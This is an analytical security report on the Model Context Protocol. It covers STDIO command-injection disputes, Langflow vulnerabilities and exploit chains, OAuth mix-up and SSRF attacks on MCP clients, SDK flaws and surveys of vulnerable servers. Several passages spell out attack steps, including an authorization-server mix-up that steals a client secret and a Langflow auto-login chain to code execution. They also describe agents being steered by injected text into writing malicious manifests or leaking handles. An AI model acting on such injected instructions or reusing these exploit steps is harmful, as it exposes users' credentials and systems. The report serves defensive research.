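Anthropic's position has a sound technical basis. STDIO exists to start a program that the user has configured, and the SDK cannot determine who chose the command. `StdioServerParameters` receives the same text whether a laptop's owner wrote it or a stranger typed it into a web form, and only the application can distinguish the two cases. The security vendor Penligent also attributed the danger to the path that untrusted input takes to the launch function, not to STDIO itself.

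Other software that starts configured programs works similarly. Python's standard `subprocess` module runs any command it receives, and if a website passes a visitor's text to it, programmers consider that a flaw in the website. Build servers such as Jenkins run commands from their settings and control who may edit those settings. Git does not copy hooks when someone downloads a repository, so a stranger's hook scripts do not arrive with the code. The editor Visual Studio Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs the folder's automated tasks. These tools restrict whose settings take effect rather than limiting their owners to a fixed list of programs.

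OX's best argument is that so many teams made the same mistake. Its researchers reported the flaw in more than 30 disclosures, and others had separately reported similar flaws in LibreChat, WeKnora and Cursor. When so many developers misuse a function in the same way, its design probably contributed. Several of the vulnerable products, including Langflow, Bisheng, Fay and LangBot, passed the user's text to `StdioServerParameters`. LangChain and FastMCP also passed the values on unchanged. A check in the SDK would therefore apply to many of these products.

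The maintainers had already accepted some responsibility for unsafe defaults when they turned on the SDKs' protection against DNS rebinding. But that case was easier because the specification already required servers to check where requests came from, and the check did not interfere with normal use, whereas blocking STDIO from starting programs would.

These are mainly implementation flaws in individual products, so OX's description of the fault as a flaw in the protocol is too broad. However, the SDK made the flaws easy to introduce and gave developers no warning. An editor can follow the specification exactly and start only commands that its owner has approved. The web applications let outsiders choose a command, and each could be corrected without a new specification. The same mistake would be possible without MCP. A product can also keep the launching feature and still be safe from strangers.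 After its 2025 fix, MCP Inspector could still start any command, but only for someone with the session token.

### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists four changes that OX proposed:

- a list of permitted commands that blocks high-risk programs by default
- manifest-only execution, in which a client starts servers from a declared description and does not accept arbitrary command text
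- a "dangerous mode" flag that developers must set to use changeable arguments
- registry rules that require manifests signed by a verified developer

OX's own findings weaken the case for a list of permitted commands. Flowise and Upsonic had such lists, and OX bypassed both with one `npx` option. Removing `npx` from the lists would break many legitimate servers, because setup instructions often use it to install and start them. If only that option were blocked, an attacker could still publish a malicious package and use `npx` to download and run it, which is the tool's normal function. Permitting Python creates the same problem, because the interpreter will run any script it is given.

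A command filter has to cover a lot because both commands and their arguments can be dangerous, and each permitted program has its own options. In July 2026, IBM disclosed that Langflow had not properly validated the command field in MCP settings (CVE-2026-17623). Another Langflow flaw involved Docker, which runs software in containers. Langflow tried to block the Docker arguments that give a container access to the host's files and devices, but its filter missed some (CVE-2026-17626).

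A third Langflow flaw supports OX's case for putting the check in the SDK. IBM's *MCP Server Configuration Validator Bypass via File Upload API* (2026) explains that Langflow validated MCP settings submitted through the usual interface but not those uploaded as a file, and did not check them again before starting the server. An attacker with an account could therefore upload arguments or environment variables that the validator would have rejected. A check at launch would have covered both paths, and the SDK is a natural place for it, though the check would still need correct rules for every program.

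Manifest-only execution would stop the `npx` bypass if each manifest fixed the whole command, including its arguments and environment variables. An attacker who can supply the manifest could still get around it. In the Windsurf attack, the agent could have written a malicious manifest as easily as it wrote a malicious settings entry.

Requiring a signature would block a manifest that the agent had made up. It would not show that a signed package is harmless, and an attacker could still sign a malicious one under a verified identity. Registries would have to vet the packages they accept, which nine of the 11 in OX's test did not do well enough. Developers also need to run their own unsigned servers during testing, so clients would need an exception, which attackers would try to exploit.

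The dangerous-mode flag would be easy to add. As flyingpenguin describes it, the flag applies only to changeable arguments, but the SDK cannot distinguish text fixed in the developer's code from text supplied by a user. In OX's example, the flag accompanies the fixed and harmless command `python myapp.py`. If every local server needed the flag, developers would copy it from the setup guide without thinking. The flag could still be a useful prompt for code reviewers. OX's commercial product now looks for code in which user input reaches STDIO settings, a more precise test because it follows the data through the program.

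OX's technical post also makes a better suggestion, which is for the developer to prepare a list of complete commands and let users choose only from it. If the entries were fixed, this would have stopped the attacks on the web settings pages, the allowlist bypasses and the hidden STDIO option. Any application can do this now without a new SDK.

But a prepared list does not suit every product. Desktop users expect to add their own servers, as do many people who build agents with Langflow or Flowise. An SDK that required a list would have to exempt these products, or their developers would have to rewrite them. OX's claim that one change would instantly protect everything built on the SDK is therefore too strong. Products also have to install the new version, and the SDK fixes for DNS rebinding took more than a year to reach every language.

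For products that must accept arbitrary servers, the remaining protection is to limit who can add them and to run them in a sandbox. Administrators have to remember that adding an STDIO server amounts to running code. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81941* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw published in September. One setting reserved custom components for administrators, and another blocked components designed to run code. A user without administrator rights could bypass both by adding an MCP component with an STDIO command.

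The maintainers' July 2026 revision did not settle the dispute. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, lists the revision's main improvements as a core that no longer keeps sessions, authorization built on OAuth, and interfaces supplied by servers. None of these restricts which command an STDIO client may start.

### Attacks on Langflow and the October flaws

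Attackers exploited Langflow in 2026, but the reported cases relied on other weaknesses. In August, Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) warned that attackers were already using CVE-2026-9198 to run code without an account. According to a researcher's post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), the attacker first got a superuser token from Langflow's automatic login, then sent Python code to a feature that was meant to validate the code but ran it. The attack did not involve starting an MCP server. On 1 September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks through another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which also let outsiders run Python code.

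There is much less evidence of attacks through the flaws that OX reported. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) shows that the Jaaz record was marked "none" for exploitation on the day it appeared, so the marking doesn't cover later attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2026-30624* (2026) includes a statistical forecast from June that put the chance of Agent Zero being exploited within 30 days at about 0.3 percent.

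On 28 October, IBM disclosed four more Langflow flaws, which affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), two of them scored 9.8 and required no account. IBM described one flaw as remote code execution through the listing of MCP tools. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how an attacker could combine the two:

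1. The attacker contacts Langflow's automatic login and receives a superuser session without a password (CVE-2026-93680). Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the token, but Langflow still issued it to anyone.
2. The attacker connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint and lists its tools, which include tools for building and running workflows.
3. The attacker creates a workflow that contains custom Python code, and Langflow runs it (CVE-2026-110186).

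Langflow acts as an MCP server in this attack but was the client in OX's. According to Trent, the code runs through Langflow's own Python components, not through STDIO settings, so the SDK change that OX wanted would not have prevented it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, connected the October flaws with OX's April report, and both attacks do begin by obtaining a session token from the automatic login. Langflow turned that feature off by default in version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, more than nine months after OX first reported its attack.

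The other two flaws required an account. One let a user with few privileges make Langflow's built-in assistant produce code that ran commands on the server, and the other exposed stored credentials. Three weeks earlier, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-93674* (2026) had recorded another code injection flaw, scored 9.8, in versions up to 1.12.2. An operator who responded by upgrading to version 1.12.8 was still exposed to all four flaws in the October bulletin.

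A public module for Metasploit, a common attack-testing program, exploits the login flaw to list a server's tools, but it does not run code. Its author tested it with automatic login turned on, and The Hacker News noted that IBM had not said whether servers with it turned off were also vulnerable. By early November, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack through either critical flaw. IBM offered no workaround, so operators had to install version 1.13.0. Cornelißen advised anyone whose server had been open to the internet to also replace the API keys stored on it, because attackers could still use any keys they had copied before the update.

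## The July 2026 specification and the theft of login credentials

Langflow's automatic login gave strangers a session on someone else's server. A client can also leak credentials to a malicious server. An MCP client usually doesn't know in advance where to log in, so it gets that information from the server it is trying to reach, before it has any reason to trust that server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) describes how a client finds the login service. The MCP server refuses the client's first request with status code 401, which means a login is required, and can include the address of a document about itself. That document names at least one authorization server, the login service that issues tokens. The client then fetches the login service's metadata, a file that lists an address for each stage of the login. Whoever runs the MCP server chooses the first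 address and can use it to control the rest. The 2025 flaw in mcp-remote let an attacker use a login address to run a command, but an attacker can also do harm with valid addresses.

### A refusal that makes the client fetch any address

In *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, the penetration tester Belt showed that a server could use a single refusal to make clients built on the Python and TypeScript SDKs send a request to any address it chose. Belt configured a client to contact only a server on port 8080 of the local machine. The server's refusal named an address on port 8888, and the client immediately sent a request there. The Python SDK had a function to check that the returned document belonged to the right server, but the function ran only after the request had gone out.

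This is server-side request forgery with the client as the victim, and the client can be made to request the same kinds of internal address as Microsoft's MarkItDown server. If the first reply looks like a valid document, it can also direct the client to a second internal address. The replies go to the client, so the attacker normally can't read them, though Belt noted that they might leak through error messages or debugging logs. The attack is therefore better suited to probing a network than to stealing data from it.

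Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one, and no fix was public when Belt published. Belt called the behaviour a bug, saying the specification requires the document to be on the same server. The July 2026 page on discovery contains no such rule. A client that follows the page exactly uses the address the server supplies, so it still makes the request.

Model Context Protocol's separate security guide says that clients running on servers MUST consider this risk. It recommends accepting only HTTPS addresses, blocking private IP addresses and applying the same checks to redirects, but each developer decides which of these measures to use.

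GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes a flaw in which the Python SDK's client also fetched addresses that a server had placed in a tool's output schema, which defines what the tool's results should look like. The new specification forbids clients from fetching such addresses automatically, according to the release candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

### The authorization-server mix-up

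In the more serious attack, the client sends its credentials to the attacker. Suppose Ana's employer has registered an assistant called Quill with Northgate, the company's login service. Northgate has given Quill a client ID and a client secret, a long-lived password that proves a request comes from Quill. Ana then connects Quill to a currency converter run by an attacker.

1. The converter refuses Quill's first request and names a login service that the attacker also runs.
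2. Quill fetches that service's metadata. The address for the login page is Northgate's real one, but the address for exchanging a login code for a token belongs to the attacker.
3. Quill opens Northgate's page. Ana sees her company's usual login screen, logs in and approves the request.
4. Northgate sends Quill a one-time code.
5. Quill sends the code to the attacker's address, together with its client secret and a proof key.
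6. The attacker presents all three to Northgate and receives a token for Ana's account.

The proof key is part of a protection called PKCE. Quill creates a secret at the start of the login and has to reveal it to exchange the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. Here, Quill gives the attacker both the code and the secret. Ana could not have detected the theft by checking the address of the login page, because the page was genuine.

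OAuth specialists call this a mix-up attack, because the client confuses two login services. It works only against a client that uses more than one. Duende Software (2026) explains that many traditional applications use only one, but an MCP client may encounter a new login service with every server it connects to.

Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* described this theft before the July specification came out. Belt's test program followed the Python SDK's login steps and sent the code, proof key and client secret to a fake service. The test also used a fake login page, so it did not show that a genuine service would accept the stolen credentials. According to Belt, Anthropic confirmed the attack was viable but closed this report as a duplicate as well. A public request to make the missing check mandatory was already open.

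### Three checks on the issuer

A login service identifies itself by a web address called its issuer. The July 2026 specification uses the issuer in three checks:

- The issuer named in the metadata must exactly match the address from which the client looked it up. If the attacker's file claims to come from Northgate, Quill has to reject it.
- A client must store its credentials under the issuer that granted them and must not use them with another. If the attacker's file names the attacker's own service, Quill may not send it the secret from Northgate.
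- Before opening the login page, the client must record which issuer it expects. If the reply includes an `iss` value, which identifies the service that sent it, the client must compare the two before sending the code anywhere. Northgate's reply would name Northgate, while Quill expected the attacker's service, so Quill would stop.

The third check has a gap, because login services SHOULD send `iss` but don't have to. Suppose Northgate leaves it out and lets anyone register a client. The attacker could register one under Quill's name and reply address, then give Quill that client ID. Quill would have no `iss` value to compare and would send the code and proof key to the attacker, even if it followed the specification exactly. The attacker could then get into Ana's account, but would not learn the client secret from Northgate.

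Lauber, who proposed the rule in March, explained in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (2026) that not every login service sends the value and that a later version of the specification may require it. Another OAuth defence has the client use a different reply address for each login service. Lauber rejected it because MCP's preferred way of registering clients relies on a fixed file, which cannot list an address for every service.

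Belt had suggested also rejecting metadata whose addresses are on different domains. That would have caught the attack without help from Northgate. But some genuine services would fail the test, including Google's, whose login page and token address are on different domains.

### From dynamic registration to metadata documents

The July revision also changes how a client gets its ID. With dynamic client registration, a client sends its details to a login service and receives an ID without human involvement. The Model Context Protocol project lists several problems with this. Each installed copy of an application usually registers separately, so an administrator may see hundreds or thousands of records for one product. Anyone can flood the service with registrations. The client also has another secret to store and can't tell whether its ID is still valid.

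A client ID metadata document replaces the registration. The developer publishes a file containing the application's name and reply addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client ID. The login service fetches the file when a user logs in. An attacker can't add their own reply address to a file on someone else's domain.

According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), the maintainers had recommended this method since November 2025. In July 2026 they deprecated dynamic registration, but login services that need it can still use it. Zuplo says a revision could remove it on 28 July 2027 at the earliest.

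Metadata documents do not prevent the confused deputy attack on the travel server, because an attacker can publish one on their own domain. The server still has to show a consent page naming the new client. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes some remote servers that shared one client ID among all their users and handled consent badly, so a single malicious link could let an attacker take over an account. The company reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September.

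The new method has two weaknesses of its own. First, desktop applications often receive the login reply at a local address on the user's computer. A malicious program there can present the real application's file, listen on the same port and intercept the code. Model Context Protocol warns that this attack is hard to detect because the login service receives the correct file and the user sees the correct name. Second, the login service now fetches an address supplied by a stranger, which exposes it to the kind of request forgery that Belt found in clients.

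### Sessions and sampling

Under earlier versions of the protocol, an HTTP server could give each client a session ID to include in its later requests. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) describes a flaw in the Python SDK, which directed each request to the session whose ID it included without checking that the sender had opened that session. A logged-in user who knew another user's session ID could therefore send messages in that user's session. The IDs were random, so an attacker would have had to find one in a log or in network traffic, according to OSV. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw.

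In another attack, Belt used a known session ID to insert a fake task into a victim's session. The task prompted the victim for credentials, and the prompt appeared to come from the trusted server.

The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so software that uses only the new version has no session ID to steal. But developers still have to keep clients' data separate in their own code. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes a leak in the TypeScript SDK that was most common on servers that already worked without sessions. If a developer used one server object for every client, the SDK could deliver one client's response to another.

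Version 1.26.0 fixed this in the SDK's first generation, but the second generation had the same problem. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that the SDK matched responses to requests by number and that every client started counting at zero, so two clients could easily have open requests with the same number. The project's own setup examples showed the unsafe arrangement. Since version 2.3.0, the SDK has refused to share a server object, so an affected server stops working properly after the update until its developer changes the code.

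The maintainers also deprecated sampling, which lets a server send a prompt to the user's model through the client. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that this allowed a server to use a language model without an account with its provider and without paying for it. A malicious server could also use sampling to send its own text to the user's model at the user's expense. Once hosts drop sampling, malicious servers will no longer be able to do this, and servers that need a model will have to pay for one themselves. The feature will keep working for at least a year after the July release.

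Servers may now send requests to the user only while handling a request from the client, a restriction that earlier versions only recommended. This prevents a server from showing prompts at random moments, but a malicious server can still ask the user for something whenever the model calls one of its tools.

### The flaw in the Python SDK

On 7 September 2026, the maintainers of the Python SDK released versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, which added issuer checks. They added the checks because the security company Cycode had found that a malicious server could steal a client's credentials, much as the currency converter does in the example above. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported this on 29 September.

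Versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 did not always check the login details they received, and could send the client secret, login code and proof key to an attacker's address. Cycode went further than Belt by exchanging the stolen credentials for a valid token, which carried all the permissions granted to the application. The client secret keeps working until someone changes it.

The flaw affects applications that use the SDK's OAuth support to connect over HTTP to a server their developer doesn't fully control. MCP servers, STDIO clients, and clients that supply their own tokens are not affected. The flaw had no CVE number as of 29 September.

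In the fixed versions, the client determines which login service to expect before fetching any details, and refuses details that name a different one. For two of the SDK's login components, however, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=".

These components, `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, let a program log in without a person, for example to produce a report every night. Without a login page, the SDK receives no reply with an `iss` value to check. The developer puts the program's credentials directly into the code, and the credentials don't identify the service that issued them. Unless the developer names that service, the upgraded SDK still follows the MCP server's directions. The flaw scores 7.5 for these two components and 6.5 for the interactive one, where a person has to start the login.

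Version 1.30.0 warns developers about the missing setting, but Python hides that type of warning by default. An older component lacks the setting, so its users have to switch to another. Developers also have to delete stored client registrations once, because the upgrade does not link them to an issuer.

Both SDKs could also leak credentials when a server redirected the client to a different domain. The client could send its API key there, and some redirects also made it resend the whole message. In the TypeScript SDK, that message could be a login request containing the client secret. KIberblick reports that updating is enough to fix this flaw, though anyone whose client may have followed such a redirect should replace the keys.

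### When the library leaves a required check off

The maintainers announced on 28 July that the Python SDK supported the new specification, but the SDK's issuer checks came 41 days later. Lauber had listed working versions of the `iss` check only for the Go and TypeScript SDKs. The OAuth standard already required the metadata check, and Belt had identified where in the Python code it was missing. Evidently, a library is said to support a version when it can exchange that version's messages, even if it doesn't enforce all its security rules.

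The TypeScript SDK has a similar problem. Since June 2025, the specification has required servers to reject tokens issued for another service. The SDK did not offer a check for this until October 2026, and the check is off by default. To use it, a developer has to set the expected server name in the SDK and write code that reads the intended recipient from each token. If the developer only sets the name, the server rejects every request.

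The maintainers have these defaults because the SDK can't determine a server's name or a secret's issuer on its own, and enforcing the check without that information would break existing applications. The SDK can detect a shared server object by itself, which may explain why the maintainers were willing to break affected servers in that case.

It would be safer for the SDK to refuse to start until the developer supplied the missing name or explicitly turned the check off. MCP Inspector does something similar with its "DANGEROUSLY" setting. Upgrades would cause more immediate trouble, but developers would notice the problem. At present, a developer can install the fixed version, see everything work and reasonably assume that the application is safe.

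*Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) argues that the specification's many optional clauses lead to SDKs that developers can easily misuse. This explains the problem with the `iss` value, which login services may omit, but not the one with the token check, which has been mandatory for more than a year. Whoever builds a server must implement that check, but most developers rely on the official SDK to follow the protocol for them. The Python and TypeScript flaws are therefore mainly SDK faults, while the optional `iss` value is a remaining weakness in the specification.

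### Akamai's warnings about the new version

The security company Akamai examined the draft specification before its release. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri (2026) credited it with ending session hijacking, unsolicited prompts and weak authentication. The credit for authentication is too generous, because authorization remains optional. They also warned of several new risks, and Akamai sells protection against such attacks. The analysis appeared on 25 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026), so it is a forecast based on a draft.

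The first warning concerns state, the information a server needs to continue a task. Without sessions, the server can send this information to the client and get it back with the next request. In an example from the release candidate announcement, a tool asks for confirmation before deleting three files. The state in the example has no signature, and anyone can decode it into a step number and three file names. If a real server accepted such state without checking it, a client could change the list of files after the user had approved it.

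A server can instead keep the state itself and give the client a handle, such as a shopping basket number. Kale points out that the model can see the handle, so injected text might get the model to reveal it. The model could not see session IDs, which travelled in message headers outside its context. But a stolen handle is useful only if the server fails to check who is using it. The maintainers' security guide forbids treating a handle as proof of identity and recommends linking each one to the logged-in user.

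Akamai's second warning is about message headers. The new version repeats the name of the requested tool in a header, so a gateway can apply its rules without reading the whole message. An attacker could name a permitted search tool in the header and a deletion tool in the message body. The gateway would let the request through, and the server might run the deletion. The specification requires servers to reject requests whose header and body name different tools, so the attack works only against a server that skips this check.

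The third risk comes from MCP Apps, interactive pages that a server supplies and the host displays. Someone could use a tool to store a malicious script, for instance in a support ticket, and the script might run when a colleague opened the page. Hosts must isolate these pages, which limits the damage, but a script could still show a fake login form or send out whatever the page displays. The maintainers say hosts can review page templates in advance, but that would not catch a script that arrives later as data.

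Finally, Zavodchik and colleagues warned that an attacker could start many long-running tasks and disconnect, leaving the server to do the work. They said starting a task takes few resources on the client's side. In the July version, however, the server decides whether a request becomes a task, so it can refuse or set limits.

None of the four has a known confirmed case under the new version. Researchers have published related flaws for three of them:

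| Warning | Closest published flaw | Why it does not confirm the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Client guesses or alters state | TypeScript SDK did not link tasks to sessions (CVE-2026-111767) | It affects an older, experimental form of tasks |
| Header and body disagree | None known | – |
| Scripts in server-supplied pages | Belt's malicious icons, which could run code in some desktop clients | Icons are a separate feature, and Anthropic closed the report as "informative" |
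| Tasks overload a server | One large request could crash a TypeScript server (CVE-2026-111768) | The attack does not use tasks |

Zavodchik told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them (*New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, 2026). The best evidence for this broader claim is the leak of responses between TypeScript clients, which Akamai did not predict. The leak could happen without an attacker if a developer had copied the project's own example.

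## What scans of thousands of servers found

Every flaw described so far was in software that a researcher had picked out, often because many people used it, so these cases don't show how common flaws are. Since 2025, several groups have scanned servers in bulk to find out, and their headline figures range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent.

### The main surveys

Hasan, Li and colleagues ran code scanners on 1,899 open-source servers for *MCP at First Glance* (2025) and reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent and tool poisoning in 5.5 percent. BlueRock, the company behind the MarkItDown finding, later analysed more than 7,000 servers and reported that 36.7 percent were potentially open to SSRF, according to the security company CloudSEK.

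Four academic teams and one independent researcher published surveys in 2026. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched open-source code for flaws that an AI agent could trigger. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how live servers handle logins. *Exposed by Design* also covered live servers, and its OAuth figure came from a wider security audit. Kraishan's study, which measured silent changes, also scanned the code behind the official registry. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) ran open-source servers and gave their tools hostile inputs.

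| Survey | Servers and how they were chosen | Method | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, 2025 | 1,899 open-source servers | Code scan | Scanner findings | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| BlueRock | More than 7,000 servers | Scan | Potential SSRF | 36.7% |
| Sun and colleagues, May 2026 | 39,884 open-source repositories | Code analysis, then test attacks through an agent | Three bug types, each confirmed by an attack | 106 new flaws, 67 with CVE numbers |
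| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live servers found through internet search engines | Contact with live servers | Type of login | 40.55% had none |
| *Exposed by Design*, July 2026 | 640 live servers from 11 sources, of which 414 were audited | Live tests | Nine categories of flaw | 68 reportable vulnerabilities, 91.8% without OAuth |
| Kraishan, August 2026 | 14,353 servers in the official registry whose code was available | Pattern matching on code | Eight categories of flaw | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% after correction |
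| Ananto and colleagues, October 2026 | 273 open-source servers that ran successfully, from 13,875 records | Hostile inputs to running tools | Behaviour at odds with the tool's description | 253 bugs in 118 servers (43%) |

### Six tools on the same servers

Much of the variation in scan results comes from the scanning tools. Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the 273 servers they had tested with their own program, ToFu.

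| Analyser | What it reports | Servers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A language model's verdict on each tool | 119 | 44% |
| ToFu | Hostile inputs that a tool wrongly accepts | 118 | 43% |
| CodeQL | Suspicious patterns in code | 95 | 35% |
| ToolFuzz | Errors and wrong answers when an agent uses a tool | 92 | 34% |
| VIPER-MCP | Unsafe paths from a tool's input to a dangerous function | 48 | 18% |
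| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, and code that does not match its documentation | 46 | 17% |

VIPER-MCP then tried to exploit its findings and succeeded on 11 servers (4 percent). At least one of the six analysers flagged 206 servers (75 percent). Claude Sonnet 5 and ToFu flagged almost the same number of servers as each other, but had only 71 in common.

ToFu's 43 percent depends on a broad definition of a bug. The program uses a language model to read each tool's description and choose checks. If a tool is described as reading files only in a workspace, for example, ToFu tries paths that lead outside it and records which files the tool opens. For some checks, the language model also writes the rule on whether the tool should reject a hostile input, so what counts as a violation depends partly on how the model interprets the description. The researchers reviewed the 508 alerts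 by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates.

Of the 253 bugs that remained, 115 were reflected output, in which a tool repeats part of its input without neutralising characters that a web page could treat as code. Another 58 let a caller insert false lines into a log. Reflected output can be harmless if nothing displays it as a web page, and false log lines can be harmless if nobody relies on the log. Only 74 were of the three types that Sun and colleagues looked for: path traversal (64), SSRF (7) and command injection (3).

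Sun and colleagues applied a much stricter test using VIPER-MCP, which traces a tool's input through the code to a function that runs commands, opens files or contacts a network. It then writes a request in ordinary language, gives it to an AI agent and revises the wording until the agent triggers the flaw or the attempt fails. One confirmed case was in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer, where a crafted file path gave an attacker full control of the agent's container. The 106 flaws amount to about 0.3 per 100 repositories, but that is a poor estimate of the share of vulnerable servers because the count excludes flaws that others had already reported and many repositories may not contain a working server.

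### How the sample and the definition change the rate

ToFu could test only servers that it could run. Ananto and colleagues discarded repositories with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and those in languages other than Python and JavaScript. Of the 1,404 remaining repositories that had at least one tool, 482 could be installed and started, and 273 of those completed a call without an outside account or a runtime error. The 43 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about connectors for services such as Jira or Slack, which need credentials and often give access to the most valuable data.

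The choice of popular repositories probably matters less. In Kraishan's census, servers with more stars were only slightly less likely to have a high-severity finding after he adjusted for age and code size.

The scans reported very different rates of SSRF. BlueRock's figure was 36.7 percent, *Exposed by Design* reported signs of it on 29 of 414 servers (7.0 percent), and ToFu's seven cases involve at most 2.6 percent of its sample. A scan for code that fetches an address without checking it will flag many servers, including some that other defences protect and some that are supposed to fetch any address. Microsoft's reply about MarkItDown shows that developers and researchers can disagree about that last group.

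Live tests can mislead too. *Exposed by Design* describes a server that took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch the address that holds a cloud machine's credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds in a baseline test. The paper treats the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach them, which is itself a flaw. But the credential service normally answers within milliseconds, so a long wait could equally mean that the connection failed.

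The figures for tool poisoning are even harder to reconcile. Hasan and colleagues reported it in 5.5 percent of servers and *Exposed by Design* reported it in 47 of 414 (11.4 percent), while Kraishan found no overt case in more than 14,000. The category in *Exposed by Design* includes tools whose definitions change without the required notification, which can happen in a routine update. The paper's text check also looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, whereas Kraishan wrote his patterns to ignore harmless uses of such phrases, such as a description that warns the model not to obey embedded instructions.

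Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand and judged 56 percent correct. Accuracy ranged from 93 percent for dependencies without a fixed version to 17 percent for command injection, where pattern matching cannot easily detect whether outside text reaches a command line. After he corrected for false alarms, the share of servers with a high-severity finding fell from 11.1 to about 7.6 percent. The corrected figure is close to the 7.2 percent from 2025, but it doesn't show that the rate has held steady, because the most common problem in his census was network exposure without a login.

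CVE counts are no more reliable. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records that seemed to concern MCP and had confirmed only 24 as of February 2026, partly because "MCP" has other meanings. CloudSEK reported more than 30 new MCP-related CVEs in January and February. Sun and colleagues later obtained 67 CVE numbers from a single project, so a rise in the total may reflect more searching rather than worse software.

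### When a missing login is a vulnerability

The highest figure in the table, 91.8 percent without OAuth, is largely due to how the sample was chosen. *Exposed by Design* excluded servers that answered with an authentication error and, by its own description, tested only servers that required no authentication. A server that properly enforced OAuth was therefore unlikely to be included. Zhou and colleagues, who kept such servers in their sample, found OAuth on 30.45 percent and a fixed token or key on another 29 percent.

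A server without OAuth may still require a login. *Exposed by Design* gives the number of servers that let callers use tools without any credential for only one July run, where it was 106 of 464 (23 percent). Zhou and colleagues found 40.55 percent. These populations also change quickly. Three days after that July run, 41.6 percent of its servers had disappeared.

Some servers have no reason to require a login. A server that offers weather forecasts or searches public documentation gives an anonymous caller nothing private, although its owner may want to limit use to control costs. Being able to see a server's list of tools is also different from being able to use them. CloudSEK cites a scan by the security company Knostic in which all 119 servers checked by hand showed their tool lists without a login, but that alone does not establish what else a caller could do.

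A missing login becomes a vulnerability when it lets a stranger do something the owner did not intend, such as read private records, use the owner's key or reach an internal network. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, exposed a company's internal customer database, letting anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. This vulnerability received the identifier CVE-2025-61510.

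A demonstration server can still be dangerous if its tools are powerful. Across its 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run commands without requiring a credential. Sun and colleagues would not count such tools as flawed, because running commands is their purpose. Both choices are reasonable, since *Exposed by Design* measured what strangers can reach, while Sun and colleagues looked for coding errors. Putting a command tool on the open internet is a deployment error even if its code has no flaws.

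A login can also fail to protect a server. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account. All 119 servers supported dynamic client registration, which the researchers needed for their tests. The most common type of flaw, found in 96.6 percent of the servers, came from that feature, so the result may not apply to companies that register each client by hand.

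### Mohiuddin's prediction

None of these surveys explains why the same errors keep appearing. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem. If so, he predicted, teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that he had since found it at five organisations, all of which had fixed it:

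- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check which IP address a request would reach and did not restrict redirects. A crafted path could send requests to internal systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a score of 8.0 and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0.
- JPMorgan Chase had a server for searching documentation with two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address.
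- Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, now restricts the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts.
- DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, ran a server for the national open-data platform that fetched addresses supplied by others.
- The city government of Tangerang in Indonesia had the same type of flaw in its server.

Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin. Most of the detail about the other cases comes from his account, including his statement that JPMorgan's security team confirmed the flaw. He also said that five servers run by US federal agencies still had unresolved findings. He wrote that, with these reports, the May argument was no longer a guess.

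He explains this most clearly in the draft on the IETF's website mentioned earlier, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), which lists him as Anas Mohiuddin Syed. He writes that the host trusts the server to limit what its tools can do, while the server trusts the host to send vetted inputs. Each side can therefore leave the checking to the other, and nobody checks what the model wrote.

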